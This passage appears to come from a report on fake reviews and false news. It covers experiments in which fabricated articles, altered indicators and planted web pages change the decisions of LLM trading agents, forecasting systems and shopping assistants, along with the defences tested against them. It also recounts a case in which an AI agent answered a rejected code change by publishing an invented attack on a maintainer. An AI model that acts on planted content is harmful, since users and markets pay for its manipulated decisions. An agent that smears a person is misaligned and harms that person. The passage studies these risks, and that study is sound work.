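Participants in these experiments judged one item at a time, without seeing the account behind it or its history, and had no money at stake. In the Trustpilot case that Which? investigated, one-time reviewers had left most of the five-star ratings. A careful shopper could have discovered this by clicking on the profiles, but not from the wording of a single review. Somebody about to spend $500 may also try harder than a volunteer who has ten minutes to judge 50 reviews.

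In other ways, spotting fakes is easier in the laboratory than in real life. Participants know that some items are fake and look for them, while most shoppers are thinking about the product. About half the items in these tests were fake, far more than on most sites. The players in the voice game also learned the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15. Shoppers rarely find out which reviews were fake, so they have little chance to improve.

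## Experiments on AI systems that read reviews and news

The volunteers in the laboratory judged the fakes themselves, but many shoppers and some investors now let software read the reviews or news for them and see only its summary, recommendation or trade. A fake review on a product page has to persuade shoppers one at a time, while a fake that gets into an AI system's input can affect everyone who relies on that system. In most experiments so far, the software has acted on the fakes, although it could in principle do better than human readers, who did no better than chance in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*.

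### Trading agents and fabricated news

A trading agent is a program in which a language model reads prices and news and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents to their accounts in 2026, and that two other brokers followed.

Wang and Saxena built a simple trading agent around GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, and gave it market data for 15 American stocks, most of them very large companies. They recorded its decision on an ordinary day's news, then added an invented item and asked again. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares. The study covers about 10,000 decisions, 6,750 of them in the main comparison. Fabricated news changed 62% of decisions, while text that tried to override the agent's instructions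 changed 14%. Reacting to news is the agent's task, so fabricated news doesn't conflict with that task the way an order to ignore the trading policy does.

When the researchers repeated the test without a fake, the agent gave its original answer all 150 times, so chance doesn't explain the 62%. In a separate test with invented events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the attacker wanted. Small wording changes that left the claim intact could cut an attack's success from 100% to zero, so the agent was responding to how the news was written and not to evidence for it.

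The attacks' success rate also depended on the stock, ranging from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, and on the owner's settings. On five stocks, attacks changed 70% of the agent's decisions when it traded aggressively and 28% when it traded conservatively.

Using a larger model only partly reduced the effect of the attacks. On the five strongest attacks, GPT-4o changed 44% of its decisions, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. It ignored fake market indicators that contradicted the real ones, but invented events, which contradicted nothing in the price data, still changed its decisions 93% of the time. GPT-5, a reasoning model, resisted invented events better (43%) but followed the fake indicators more often, and it changed 45% of its decisions overall. Some of the changes in GPT-4o's and GPT-5's decisions may be ordinary variation between runs, since the 150 repeats without a fake used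 only GPT-4o-mini.

### Which teams of agents resisted

Some trading systems divide the work among several agents. Wang and Saxena tested three arrangements on eight stocks, with the same fakes for each.

| Arrangement | How it works | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and trades | 75% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and a trader acts on the record | 74% |
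| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader | 28% |
| Star | Three analysts report separately to an aggregator, which briefs the trader | 9% |

In the star layout, the aggregator compared the false story with the other analysts' reports and gave the trader a hedged summary. In the debate, discussion made the story look like a consensus. The story appeared in at least one team member's output in every run, so the star layout worked because the trader declined to act, not because anyone removed the story.

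The 9% may make the star look better than it is. On normal news it traded only one of the eight stocks, as did the single agent. That is too few to show whether it is careful or just passive. A team that discounts a lone dramatic report may also be slow to act when such a report is true.

### Sixty days of Bitcoin

An agent that reads false news every day could drift further from its normal behaviour, or learn to weigh the news against prices. In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 60 days of Bitcoin data from March and April 2023 and added altered news each day. The software that altered the news learned from its earlier successes. It could also change the agent's instructions, which someone who only publishes false news cannot do.

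Fakes made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved but changed only 16 of its 60 decisions (26.67%). The best rival attack changed 13, so the ranking depends on a difference of three decisions. When the agent also received a summary of past price movements, the fakes changed 11.

The effect on profits was smaller still. The agent earned 22.3% with the fakes and 23.5% without them. It earned more, between 40% and 53%, under the three rival attacks. Similarly, in Wang and Saxena's test over two months of past prices, repeated false good news left the average $10,000 account $1,309 better off, mostly because of one stock, and false bad news left it $309 worse off. An attacker can control what an agent buys without making its owner poorer, so trading losses are an unreliable sign of an attack.

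### One false article and a forecast

Forecasting systems search the news and predict events such as share price moves or election results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested them on 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. For each question they wrote one false article and placed it at the top of what the model read. Among forecasts that had disagreed with the article before the model read it, 82% on stocks and 74% on prediction markets switched to agree with it. The models came from five companies and were newer than those in Wang and Saxena's study.

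Rerunning the stock forecasts without a false article reversed 17% of them. A false article changed 64% of stock decisions, while a genuine article in the same position changed 22%. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the effect comes from the invented claim and not from the extra document. But they wrote each false article to bear directly on its question, and a genuine article that did the same might have been just as influential. The result shows that the models rely on the articles they are given, but it doesn't show that false claims influence them more than true ones.

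Variation between runs may also explain some of the changes in the Bitcoin study. In another of Zhang and Stadie's tests, re-running without any changes altered 18% of decisions. If the Bitcoin agent's decisions varied as much, about 11 of its 16 changes would have happened anyway.

Giving the model a false article directly leaves out the cost of reach. Zhang and Stadie therefore also put the false article into an archive and let each system search for itself. They rebuilt two leading systems from published descriptions and compared them with a system that searches once.

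| System | Found the article (stocks) | Forecasts reversed (stocks) | Found the article (politics) | Forecasts reversed (politics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 17% | 33% | 33% | 31% |
| AIA Forecaster, ten agents | 88% | 33% | 98% | 63% |
| Grok system, eight runs | 90% | 41% | 97% | 74% |

Systems that search widely find more genuine news but are also more likely to find the fake article. Each archive held at most about 4,500 short passages, so a fake article is probably much harder to find on the open web. The fake article did not cause all the reversals in stock forecasts, since the one-search system's forecasts reversed 20% of the time even when it missed the article.

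Users would struggle to notice the damage because overall forecast accuracy on the stock questions changed little, from 48% without the attacker's article to 52% with it. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The article was right about half the time, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

When Zhang and Stadie asked the models whether each passage was fabricated, they flagged 98% of the false passages and 46% of the genuine ones. At those rates, 90% of the items flagged in a news feed would be genuine if 5% of the feed were false. Two published defences, one that removes suspicious passages and one that splits the archive between separate runs, could each stop an attack that used a single article. Used together, they discarded 39% of the genuine news and needed 48 model calls instead of one. Sixteen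 adapted articles still reversed 18% of opposing forecasts, twice the background rate. Splitting the archive also requires control over it, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have.

### Amazon's review summaries

Amazon introduced AI summaries of reviews on its product pages in August 2023. The software finds themes that many reviews mention, classifies whether those reviews are positive about each theme, and writes a short paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the themes do not affect the summary.

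Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that summarising common themes favours fakes, because paid reviewers tend to praise the same general merits. In an archive of reviews that earlier research had linked to paid reviewers, 50% of the fakes mentioned a common theme, compared with 42% of the others. If ten reviews in 100 are fake and a summary uses only the reviews that mention a common theme, it would draw on about five fakes and 38 genuine reviews, raising the fakes' share from 10% to 12%. That is a fairly small distortion, though fakes are also more positive than genuine reviews.

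They then collected 16,921 products from Amazon in September 2025. Nobody knows which of these had fake reviews, so they used two stand-ins. The first was whether Amazon itself was the seller, which makes fakes unlikely, and the second was a low grade from a website that rates the credibility of reviews. Among products from other sellers, summaries for those with low grades were about a tenth of a star more positive than the rest, after controlling for the products' ratings. The gap between summaries for products sold by Amazon and those sold by others disappeared above $100. This supports fake reviews as the explanation, because a seller who buys a review has to refund the product's price, which makes fakes more expensive for higher-priced products.

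After the summaries appeared, the sales ranks of suspicious products improved by about 20% relative to others, and those of Amazon's own products worsened by about 10%. The first figure is imprecise, with a range of roughly 6% to 33%. The website's grades reflect the reviews two years after the launch, so some of these sellers may have bought fake reviews in the meantime and gained sales that way. Zhai and Ching built their sample from search results, which would not have included products that had failed by 2025.

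### Assistants that recommend and buy

A recommendation assistant searches the web before it answers, so a false page can affect its advice even if the page isn't on a shop's website. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, tested 12 models on 225 products. They saved the ten web pages that a search returned for each product, then replaced the leading real brand with an invented one in the top three. The models recommended the invented brand 13% to 74% of the time, and 43% on average. A check of 275 cases with the original pages found no recommendations of the invented brand.

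The rate at which models recommended the fake was 82% for restaurants and 23% for phones and computers, where the models know the real brands well. Turning on step-by-step reasoning made two models more likely to recommend the fake, by 9 and 18 percentage points. Telling models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands raised the average rate by 10.5 percentage points. Filters that required wider agreement removed at least 90% of the fakes but also more than half of the legitimate recommendations.

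The experiment starts with pages that already rank at the top, so it leaves out what the attacker would pay to get there. A single altered page had an effect up to 27% of the time in first place, but almost never in a lower position. The top position may be affordable, since at least 52% of the first-ranked pages came from sites where anyone with an account can write. Luo and Chen also cite a March 2026 Chinese television investigation in which operators got a fake brand into AI assistants' top recommendations within hours by planting fake reviews.

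Shopping agents also choose the product. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), a higher rating made 14 of 17 models 30 to 80 percentage points more likely to choose a product, a much larger effect than it had on people. This suggests that a fake review that raises a product's rating is worth more when the buyer is an agent, though the experiment did not include fake reviews.

Agents respond less reliably to small differences in rating. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave agents a mock shop with eight products in each category. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical rivals, one older model failed to choose it 72% of the time and another always chose it. The models also had different preferences. One chose the same fitness watch 45% of the time, while two others chose it about 25% of the time.

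### Whether markets become more fragile

Wang and Saxena argue that thousands of agents reading the same feed could make the same trade within seconds. They found that the same fakes, presented as ordinary headlines, changed between 46% and 72% of decisions by four models from three companies. This is evidence that the models share a weakness, but it also means that many agents would not have changed their decisions. Agents with different owners would also hold different stocks and follow different settings.

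None of the three studies showed an effect on market prices. The trading simulations replayed past markets, so an agent's orders could not change prices and nobody could trade against its mistakes. In a real market, anyone who finds that a story is false can profit by trading against the agents that acted on it. False news also moved prices before these agents existed, as the Associated Press tweet did in 2013.

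The risk also depends on how much money the agents trade. Wang and Saxena's agent placed about $16,000 of orders per attack, nearly all the money it could use. At that rate, 62,500 agents would be needed to buy $1 billion of Apple shares, a small part of a normal day's trading. But 250 agents could supply the $4 million that 2,000 followers put into the invented pump-and-dump described earlier. The risk is therefore probably greatest for shares in tiny companies, provided owners let their agents trade them. These experiments did not test such shares. Wang and Saxena don't estimate how many agents are trading, and leave open how many it would take to start a crash.

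AI agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday 2026, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). If they had accounted for the same share of the $15.6 billion that Americans spent online on Cyber Monday, a figure from *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (Adobe, 2026), they would have spent about $2.5 million. More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, and Adobe found that AI services sent 91% more traffic to shops' websites than a year earlier. For now, a fake that distorts a summary or a recommendation can affect far more purchases than one that fools a shopping agent, although a person still decides whether to buy.

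## Prosecutions and disclosed incidents

Researchers staged the attacks on trading agents and forecasting systems, but court and regulatory cases involve real attackers. In a few of these cases, the record shows what the attacker used AI for and gives rough figures for the attacker's costs and gains, including the penalty.

### The forged bid for Touchstone

Christopher Woolcott, a Londoner in trouble with the tax authority, made the bogus £154 million bid for Touchstone Exploration. He had bought nearly £70,000 of its shares between May and November 2024. He then posed as an invented private equity firm and offered about twice the company's market value. If Touchstone had announced the bid, his shares could have doubled in value, gaining him around £70,000.

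He backed the offer with a forged HSBC letter showing £217 million in an account and a letter from a made-up solicitor at a real law firm. Tech Times UK reports that he admitted using ChatGPT for document templates and guidance. He downloaded the logos from Google and improvised the signatures. AI probably saved him a day or two of work, worth perhaps £200, or 0.3% of what he had put into the shares.

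Better documents would not have saved the offer, because Touchstone's chief executive thought a cash bid at nearly double the share price was too good to be true. Colliander (2026) reports in *Lät ChatGPT fejka miljardbud* that the company had noticed several warning signs before the chief executive agreed to meet the buyer's representative. Woolcott came to the meeting himself, using another false name and a Boston accent, and pressed for a public announcement.

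Because his stake was small, he needed an implausibly high offer to make much money. A bid 30% above the market price would have been easier to believe, but it would have earned him only about £21,000.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, opened an investigation in March 2025. Its investigators linked three phone numbers, used for different invented people, to one handset. They also had trading records and CCTV footage, and a parking payment placed Woolcott's car near the shop where he had posted the documents. None of this evidence depended on the wording of the letters, so it would have been just as useful against a forger who wrote them without AI.

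Woolcott pleaded guilty to one count of fraud and three of forgery, according to the FCA's *Man pleads guilty to fraud and forgery offences*. The court sentenced him to two years in prison, suspended for two years, according to the FCA's *Man sentenced over £154m fake takeover bid targeting UK-listed company* (2026). This generally means he stays free unless he offends again. The court also ordered 200 hours of unpaid work and a little over £4,600 in costs.

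If an hour of unpaid work is worth £13 (an assumption), the costs and the work come to about £7,200. Suppose the bid had a one in ten chance of reaching the market. It was then worth £7,000 on average if he wasn't caught and nothing if he was, since a court can confiscate the profit. On these assumptions, the £7,200 would have made the scheme lose money on average if the chance of getting caught was above about one half. There is also a criminal record and the threat of prison, which most people would fear far more than the £7,200.

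### A fake bid with no AI on record

Fake takeover bids are older than generative AI. BNN Bloomberg (2024) mentions American criminal cases from 2016 and 2018, one of which ended in a two-year prison sentence. A closer comparison is former property executive Jonathan Larmore's 2023 bid for WeWork, an office-rental company. The figures for his bid come from the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Real Estate CEO Sentenced To Five Years In Prison*.

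| | Touchstone | WeWork |
|---|---|---|
| Outlay | Nearly £70,000 in shares | Over $775,000 in shares and options |
| Price offered | About twice the market price | Over eight times the market price |
| AI's part | Document templates and guidance | None on record |
| Route to investors | The company's board, which announced nothing | A press release |
| Effect on the share price | None, as the bid stayed private | Up more than 150% after hours |
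| Hoped-for gain | About £70,000 | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Sentence | Two years, suspended | Five years in prison |

WeWork's share price rose more than 70% soon after Larmore issued the press release. He did not need anyone at WeWork to believe it, whereas Woolcott had to convince a board that knew its own company's value. This difference fits the earlier evidence on false news, in which the channel mattered more than the writing.

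Larmore failed because most of his options expired before he published. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that prosecutors asked for seven and a quarter to nine years even though he never made a profit. Several differences could explain the gap between his sentence and Woolcott's. Woolcott pleaded guilty while Larmore went to trial, the sums were very different, and only Larmore's bid moved a price that other people were paying.

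### AI text and hired posters in Singapore

In September 2026 Singapore's competition authority announced its largest fake-review investigation by number of businesses. Starting in 2023 or earlier, a provider had sold reviews to about 100 businesses to be posted on sites including Google, Tripadvisor and Trustpilot. According to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026), the provider's owner admitted generating the text, recruiting and paying people to post it, and taking steps to make it look authentic.

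AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that the reviews were AI-generated and posted by people recruited on the messaging app Telegram. So the provider had automated the writing but still paid people for their accounts, as the price data would lead us to expect.

The packages cost S$139 to S$219. If each of the 100 businesses had bought one mid-priced package, the provider would have taken in about S$18,000, or more with repeat orders. He also offered to replace reviews that platforms removed, up to a limit of 30%. If that limit applied to the size of the package, it suggests he expected more than 70% of his reviews to survive, close to the 68% estimated earlier for fakes on Amazon after 53 days. The offer was only a sales promise, though, and customers may have had trouble enforcing it.

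CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) found that six businesses, including a law firm and a funeral home, had used two suppliers of fake reviews. Rahman's *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (2026) found listings at S$1 to S$2 a review. Musser's figure of 44 US cents for a human-written post would be a small part of a S$5 price (US$3.90, at about 78 US cents to the Singapore dollar), as with the £4 reviews sold in Britain. At S$1, it would take more than half the price and leave very little for whoever posts the review. AI text may therefore matter most at the bottom of the market, where it could allow prices too low to cover a paid writer.

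The penalties were light. Forty-five of the 47 businesses in the first phase of the investigation admitted buying reviews. They agreed to stop, remove the fakes, and display an apology for six months on their websites, social media accounts and premises. Two refused the authority's terms and remain under investigation. The provider must also apologise and has volunteered to donate his proceeds to charity. The published terms include no fine.

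A penalty equal to the proceeds is a weak deterrent. A provider with a 30% chance of getting caught can expect, on average, to keep 70% of the proceeds, minus the cost of posting. The apology may do more harm than the penalty, at least to a law firm or clinic whose customers read it.

An earlier Singapore case shows the risk of using real people's details to save money on accounts. A car-detailing business used ChatGPT to write five-star reviews of itself and submitted them with its customers' details, without their knowledge (Baker McKenzie, 2025). This cost almost nothing, but any of those customers might notice, and one did and complained. Investigators then found seven more such cases, according to the CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025). By then the business had been posting fake reviews for two years.

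### Extortion by one-star reviews

Some extortionists post bad reviews and then offer to remove them for money. The victim pays them directly, so they don't need to own a competing business or hold a position in a company's shares. In July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, *The New York Times* reported that restaurants in several American cities had received bursts of one-star Google ratings, followed by emails demanding a $75 gift card.

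Many of those ratings had no text, so AI could not have made them cheaper. Eighteen American phone confirmations for each restaurant, at 26 cents each, cost $4.68. The scheme covers that cost if more than one restaurant in 16 pays, assuming that each confirmation yields a working account. AI might help write the emails, or complaints detailed enough to survive moderation. The $75 demand also suggests that the attacker saw little risk of punishment, because few victims will hire a lawyer over that amount.

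### An AI agent's attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a named person, apparently without anyone telling it to. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He had rejected a code change from the agent, and the project requires a human to take part in any new code. The agent searched his past contributions and personal information, then posted an article accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. The article included invented details, and the agent later posted an apology.

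Shambaugh reports in a follow-up that the agent's operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the operator says he neither requested the article nor read it before publication, and that he left the agent running for six more days. Nobody has confirmed his account, which is the version most favorable to him.

The case only partly fits the definition of a fabricated reputational attack, because the article appeared under the agent's own name rather than posing as independent testimony, and nobody stood to make money. It is still useful evidence of what such an attack requires. The operator paid for some computing time, wrote a few short messages and has faced no known penalty. Shambaugh points out that anyone can run such an agent on a home computer and that tracing its owner is impossible in practice. The operator's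 identity became an issue only because he chose to write in.

Laws against fraud and market manipulation generally require intent, which is hard to prove against someone who published an article without reading it. A private individual suing for defamation may have to prove only carelessness, but must first identify whom to sue.

Shambaugh calls the attack ineffectual. He worries more about later readers, such as an employer's AI system that finds the article while checking a job application. His worry seems reasonable given the experiments in which one false page changed a model's forecast or recommendation, though nobody has tested this on job applicants.

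### Who pays under the laws on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had a specific rule against fake reviews since 21 October 2024. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices:

- writing, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience, including AI-generated ones
- paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
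- reviews by company insiders who hide the connection
- company-run review sites that claim to be independent
- suppressing bad reviews with groundless threats
- buying or selling fake followers and views

A star rating without text also counts as a review, so the rule would cover the restaurant extortionists' ratings.

The maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation applies to businesses that knew, or should have known, that they were breaking the rule. In December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten companies. The rule does not reach the sites that host the reviews. American law shields them from liability for what outsiders post, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*

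British law also covers platforms that host fake reviews. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can fine businesses that commission fakes, and sites that fail to take reasonable steps against them, without going to court. The maximum is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A small restaurant with 18 fakes faces a higher maximum under the American rule, $955,584. A big platform faces no American penalty for the reviews it hosts, while a tenth of its turnover could be billions. Platforms decide how many fakes stay up, which affects the economics of fake reviews more than the writing does, so the British approach puts pressure on the more important factor.

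In September 2024 the FTC also tried to act against the writing of fake reviews by suing Rytr, whose AI writing tool had an option for generating reviews. According to ABC News, the FTC alleged that some subscribers used it to produce hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews for garage door repairers, sellers of "replica" designer handbags and others. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the review service.

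Two of the five commissioners had opposed the case. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, argued that a tool with honest uses does not become illegal because some customers might cheat with it. By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

The reversal probably changed attackers' costs very little. Any general chatbot can write a review, so closing one specialised service would at most have sent its customers to other tools, much as the propagandists in Musser's analysis could switch to an open model. The stronger argument for the original case is that a service sold for writing reviews makes cheating look normal to a small business, though no one has measured that effect.

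Stock manipulation carries prison sentences. Larmore was convicted of securities fraud and tender offer fraud. In Britain, misleading the market is an offence with a maximum sentence of ten years, but Woolcott was convicted of ordinary fraud and forgery, perhaps because his bid never reached the market. Colliander also reports that a Swedish appeal court recently classed hyping shares on X as gross market manipulation, so posts alone can count as manipulation.

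### What a fake review costs in expected fines

The maximum American penalty is about 13,600 times the Singapore price of a fake review, $3.90. If one fake review in 13,600 drew that penalty, the attacker's expected cost per review would double.

A study quoted by ABC News gives a sense of scale. The Transparency Company, a watchdog that uses software to find fakes, examined 73 million reviews of American home, legal and medical services and judged nearly 14% of them likely fake. That is about ten million reviews. Doubling the cost of all of them would take around 750 maximum penalties, or $40 million. (The price comes from another country, and the software's error rate is unknown.)

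In theory, a single company with 750 fake reviews could owe the whole $40 million. A roofing firm worth $200,000 cannot pay that, so its F is at most $200,000 however many reviews it bought. If the fakes would earn the firm $2,000, as in the earlier example, they stop being profitable when the chance of losing everything exceeds one in 100, a much higher threshold than the one in 480 calculated from the full penalty. Once the maximum fine exceeds what a small firm can pay, raising it further does not deter the firm, and only a higher chance of getting caught does.

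Most firms probably judge that chance to be low. Kay Dean, a former federal investigator who runs the group Fake Review Watch, told ABC News that she can find hundreds or even thousands of fake reviews on any given day, working alone and without automation.

### Cases that never reach the record

Prosecutions show how many attackers were caught, but estimating k also requires knowing how many tried. Court records would show the same single conviction whether there had been ten attempts or a thousand.

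Biologists estimate animal populations by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. The same method could give a rough total of buyers in Singapore. The authority named 45 firms as its first group of admitted buyers, and CNA's reporters found six buyers on their own. If one of the six were among the 45, the estimate would be 45 × 6 / 1, or 270 buyers. If three were, it would be 90. Anybody could make the comparison, because the firms have to publish apologies. But the method assumes that the two searches were independent. If both started from the same suppliers, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

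The attackers who got caught were also careless in ways that others may not be. Woolcott ran several false identities from one handset, Larmore let his options expire, and the car-detailing business signed its reviews with the names of real customers. Their failures are weak evidence of how a patient attacker would fare.

AI use is even harder to detect than the attack. It is on record in the Touchstone case because Woolcott told investigators about it, and the Singapore provider likewise admitted using AI to generate the reviews. If an attacker says nothing, there may be no sign that AI was used, since convictions rest on evidence from phones, payments and trades. Prosecutions of AI-assisted schemes may therefore already be common without anyone having recorded AI's role.

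These cases also lag behind the technology. Woolcott bought his shares in 2024 and was sentenced in November 2026, and the Singapore provider was in business by 2023. The cases mostly show what people did with the models of two or three years ago, when a person still had to assemble the documents and carry out each step. At the same pace, prosecutions of attackers who handed the whole job to the agents of 2026 would reach the courts in 2028.

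## Models of whole markets: misinformation and mistrust

Court cases and field studies mostly describe what one attacker did to one target, but other people react too. Buyers who hear about fakes start to discount honest praise, rivals cut their prices or begin to cheat as well, and the platform decides how much cheating to tolerate. Economists have built models that follow these reactions through a whole market. The early models were purely theoretical, while a recent one uses data on Amazon products whose sellers bought reviews.

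### Newcomers pay for free identities

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled a site where strangers deal with each other and anyone can start again under a new name for free. In each round the site pairs its users at random. If both are honest, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see what each name has done, but not who is behind it. After each round a share α of the users leaves, and the same number of new users arrives.

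If names were permanent, users could punish a cheater in the next round, and nearly everyone would be honest. With free names, a cheater can take the extra 1 and come back as a newcomer. Users then stay honest only if newcomers do badly enough that nobody wants to become one again. Under the best arrangement Friedman and Resnick found, established users sometimes cheat newcomers, and newcomers put up with it.

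Suppose 10% of users leave each round. A cheat gains 1 now and has a 90% chance of being there next round, so starting again must cost at least 1/0.9, or 1.11. To make it cost that much, established users have to cheat the newcomers they meet 58% of the time. An established user then earns 1.06 a round on average, and a newcomer loses 0.05. The average over all users is

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is 0.947 here, about 5% less than with permanent names. If 20% of users leave each round, the loss is 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large market where people sometimes make mistakes. They saw the same pattern on real sites. New eBay sellers may have to accept lower prices, and people who trade game cards by post expect the partner without a record to send first.

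The model doesn't include writing, so cheaper text doesn't change its results. The price of a new identity does, and a fee of 1.11 could replace the bad treatment of newcomers. But no single fee suits everybody. If some users care about money a hundredth as much as others, deterring them takes a fee of 111, while a poorer user expects to earn only 10 in a whole career on the site. Friedman and Resnick preferred to have an intermediary issue each person one permanent pseudonym per site, using encryption so that the intermediary never learns whose it is. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, takes up a similar idea as a remedy for online abuse.

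The model also assumes that the public record is true, but fake reviews falsify it. If a cheat in the example could buy a convincing good record for less than 1.11, it would be profitable to cheat, discard the name and buy another record. The dues that newcomers pay would then deter nobody. AI moves the cost of a fake record closer to that threshold on sites where a good record consists of text from cheap accounts, but it has little effect where each review requires a purchase.

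### Everyone inflates and nobody gains

In Dellarocas's *Strategic Manipulation of Internet Opinion Forums* (2006), sellers can inflate their own ratings, and buyers know it. Buyers estimate the usual inflation and subtract it. If sellers of good products inflate more, the gap between the ratings of good and bad products widens, and buyers learn more than they would from honest ratings. They learn less if sellers of bad products inflate more, because the gap narrows.

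Good sellers inflate their ratings more than bad sellers do when an extra fraction of a star, after the cost of faking it, is worth more to them. This could happen if sales rise increasingly fast as the rating climbs. Gandhi and colleagues consider that plausible, because ratings also affect a product's place in search results.

Even when ratings stay informative, sellers can waste money manipulating them. Dellarocas found that if honest opinions are precise enough, every type of seller would be better off if nobody could manipulate ratings, yet any seller who stopped alone would lose out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra star in buyers' estimate is worth $1,000 to a seller, and that adding x stars costs $5,000x². The seller's best choice is to add 0.1 stars, for $50. Every seller does the same and buyers subtract 0.1, so each seller has spent $50 for nothing. A seller who stops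 alone saves the $50 but looks 0.1 stars worse and loses $100.

If faking becomes ten times cheaper, at $500x², each seller adds a full star and spends $500. The waste grows tenfold because fakes are cheaper. If the cost of faking keeps falling towards zero, spending in this example grows without limit. Real star ratings stop at five, so sellers would instead cluster at the top, where buyers can't tell them apart.

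Evidence from Amazon goes against the hopeful version of the theory. Gandhi and colleagues define a product's quality as the chance that a genuine reviewer gives it a positive review. They estimate that this chance averages 0.41 for products whose sellers bought fake reviews and 0.64 for the others. They also cite research on the Chinese marketplace Taobao, where the better sellers chose to join a scheme that rewards reviewers. Unlike payments for fake reviews, the rewards in such schemes usually go to reviewers who complain too, so a seller of bad products has little reason to join.

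### Readers who know that some reviews are fake

Glazer, Herrera and Perry (2020) modelled readers who know that some reviews are fake and adjust for it. Gandhi and colleagues list this paper among those concluding that fake reviews may even benefit consumers. That result depends on readers correctly predicting how much sellers cheat.

A simple calculation, not taken from their model, shows how much such readers can still learn. Suppose half of all products are good, and that genuine reviews are positive 80% of the time for good products and 20% of the time for bad ones. One positive review then raises the chance that a product is good from 50% to 80%. If half of all reviews are fake praise, it raises the chance only to 60%, and if nine in ten are, to 52%. These readers' estimates are still right on average, but as fakes become free and plentiful, they learn almost nothing from praise.

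A negative review still cuts the chance that the product is good to 20%. But if nine in ten reviews are fake, only 8% of a bad product's reviews would be negative. Negative reviews also stay informative only as long as nobody fakes them.

*Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp) models a market in which some readers take every review at face value. In this model, fake reviews stay persuasive and blend in with real ones. Making more people aware of fakes has opposite effects on naive and aware readers, so a public warning can help one group while harming the other.

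### What shoppers believe about Amazon

The theories disagree largely because they make different assumptions about who cheats and what readers believe. Gandhi and colleagues measured both, reusing the sample of about 1,500 Amazon products from the Facebook groups, along with close competitors. They estimated how many reviews were fake by looking for reviewers who had given five stars to several suspect products. These reviewers wrote an average of 47% of the five-star reviews on products known to have bought fakes, and 0.6% of the reviews on honest sellers' products.

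They also ran a paid survey in July 2023, in which 401 people passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each saw ten product pages copied from Amazon, with randomly altered star ratings and review counts, and used a slider to estimate how likely the seller was to have bought fake reviews. A participant who chose x% earned x cents if the seller had bought fakes and 100 − x cents if not.

| | Shoppers' average answer | Researchers' own data |
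|---|---|---|
| Share of Amazon products with bought reviews | 31% | 19% |
| Chance that a product shown had bought reviews, when it had | 42% | 100% |
| Chance that a product shown had bought reviews, when it had not | 39% | 0% |
| Share of a cheating product's reviews that are fake | 38% | 47% |

Shoppers overestimated how many sellers cheat, underestimated how much those sellers cheat, and could hardly tell them from honest sellers. They were more suspicious of high ratings but paid little attention to the number of reviews. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, a large number of reviews is one of the best signs of an honest rating. In a second survey of 100 people, participants chose to open the reviews in 86% of cases before answering, but reading them didn't help. Those who read them put the chance of cheating at 35.2% for cheats'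 products and 34.8% for honest sellers' products.

The payment rule is flawed because a participant who only wanted money would have picked 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks the chance is 40%, for example, expects to earn 52 cents by choosing 40% but 60 cents by choosing zero. The average answers suggest that most people said what they thought, though a few strategic zeros could have pulled the averages down. The answers may also be too high, since shoppers gave an average chance of 11% even for an Amazon gift card.

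### From beliefs to sales

Gandhi and colleagues then used data on 3,832 products over 47 weeks to estimate how sales respond to price and to the quality shoppers expect. A 1% rise in expected quality increased sales by about 1.5%, and a 1% rise in price cut them by 1.9% on average. They used these estimates to simulate the same markets with and without fake reviews, and with and without mistrust, letting sellers reset their prices each time. The figures below come from their December 2024 draft. Consumer welfare is the dollar value shoppers get from their purchases beyond what they pay.

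| | No fakes, full trust | Fakes, full trust | No fakes, mistrust | Fakes and mistrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer welfare | $158.8m | −0.8% | +0.2% | −0.7% |
| Units sold by cheats | 0.66m | +27.6% | −3.0% | +25.4% |
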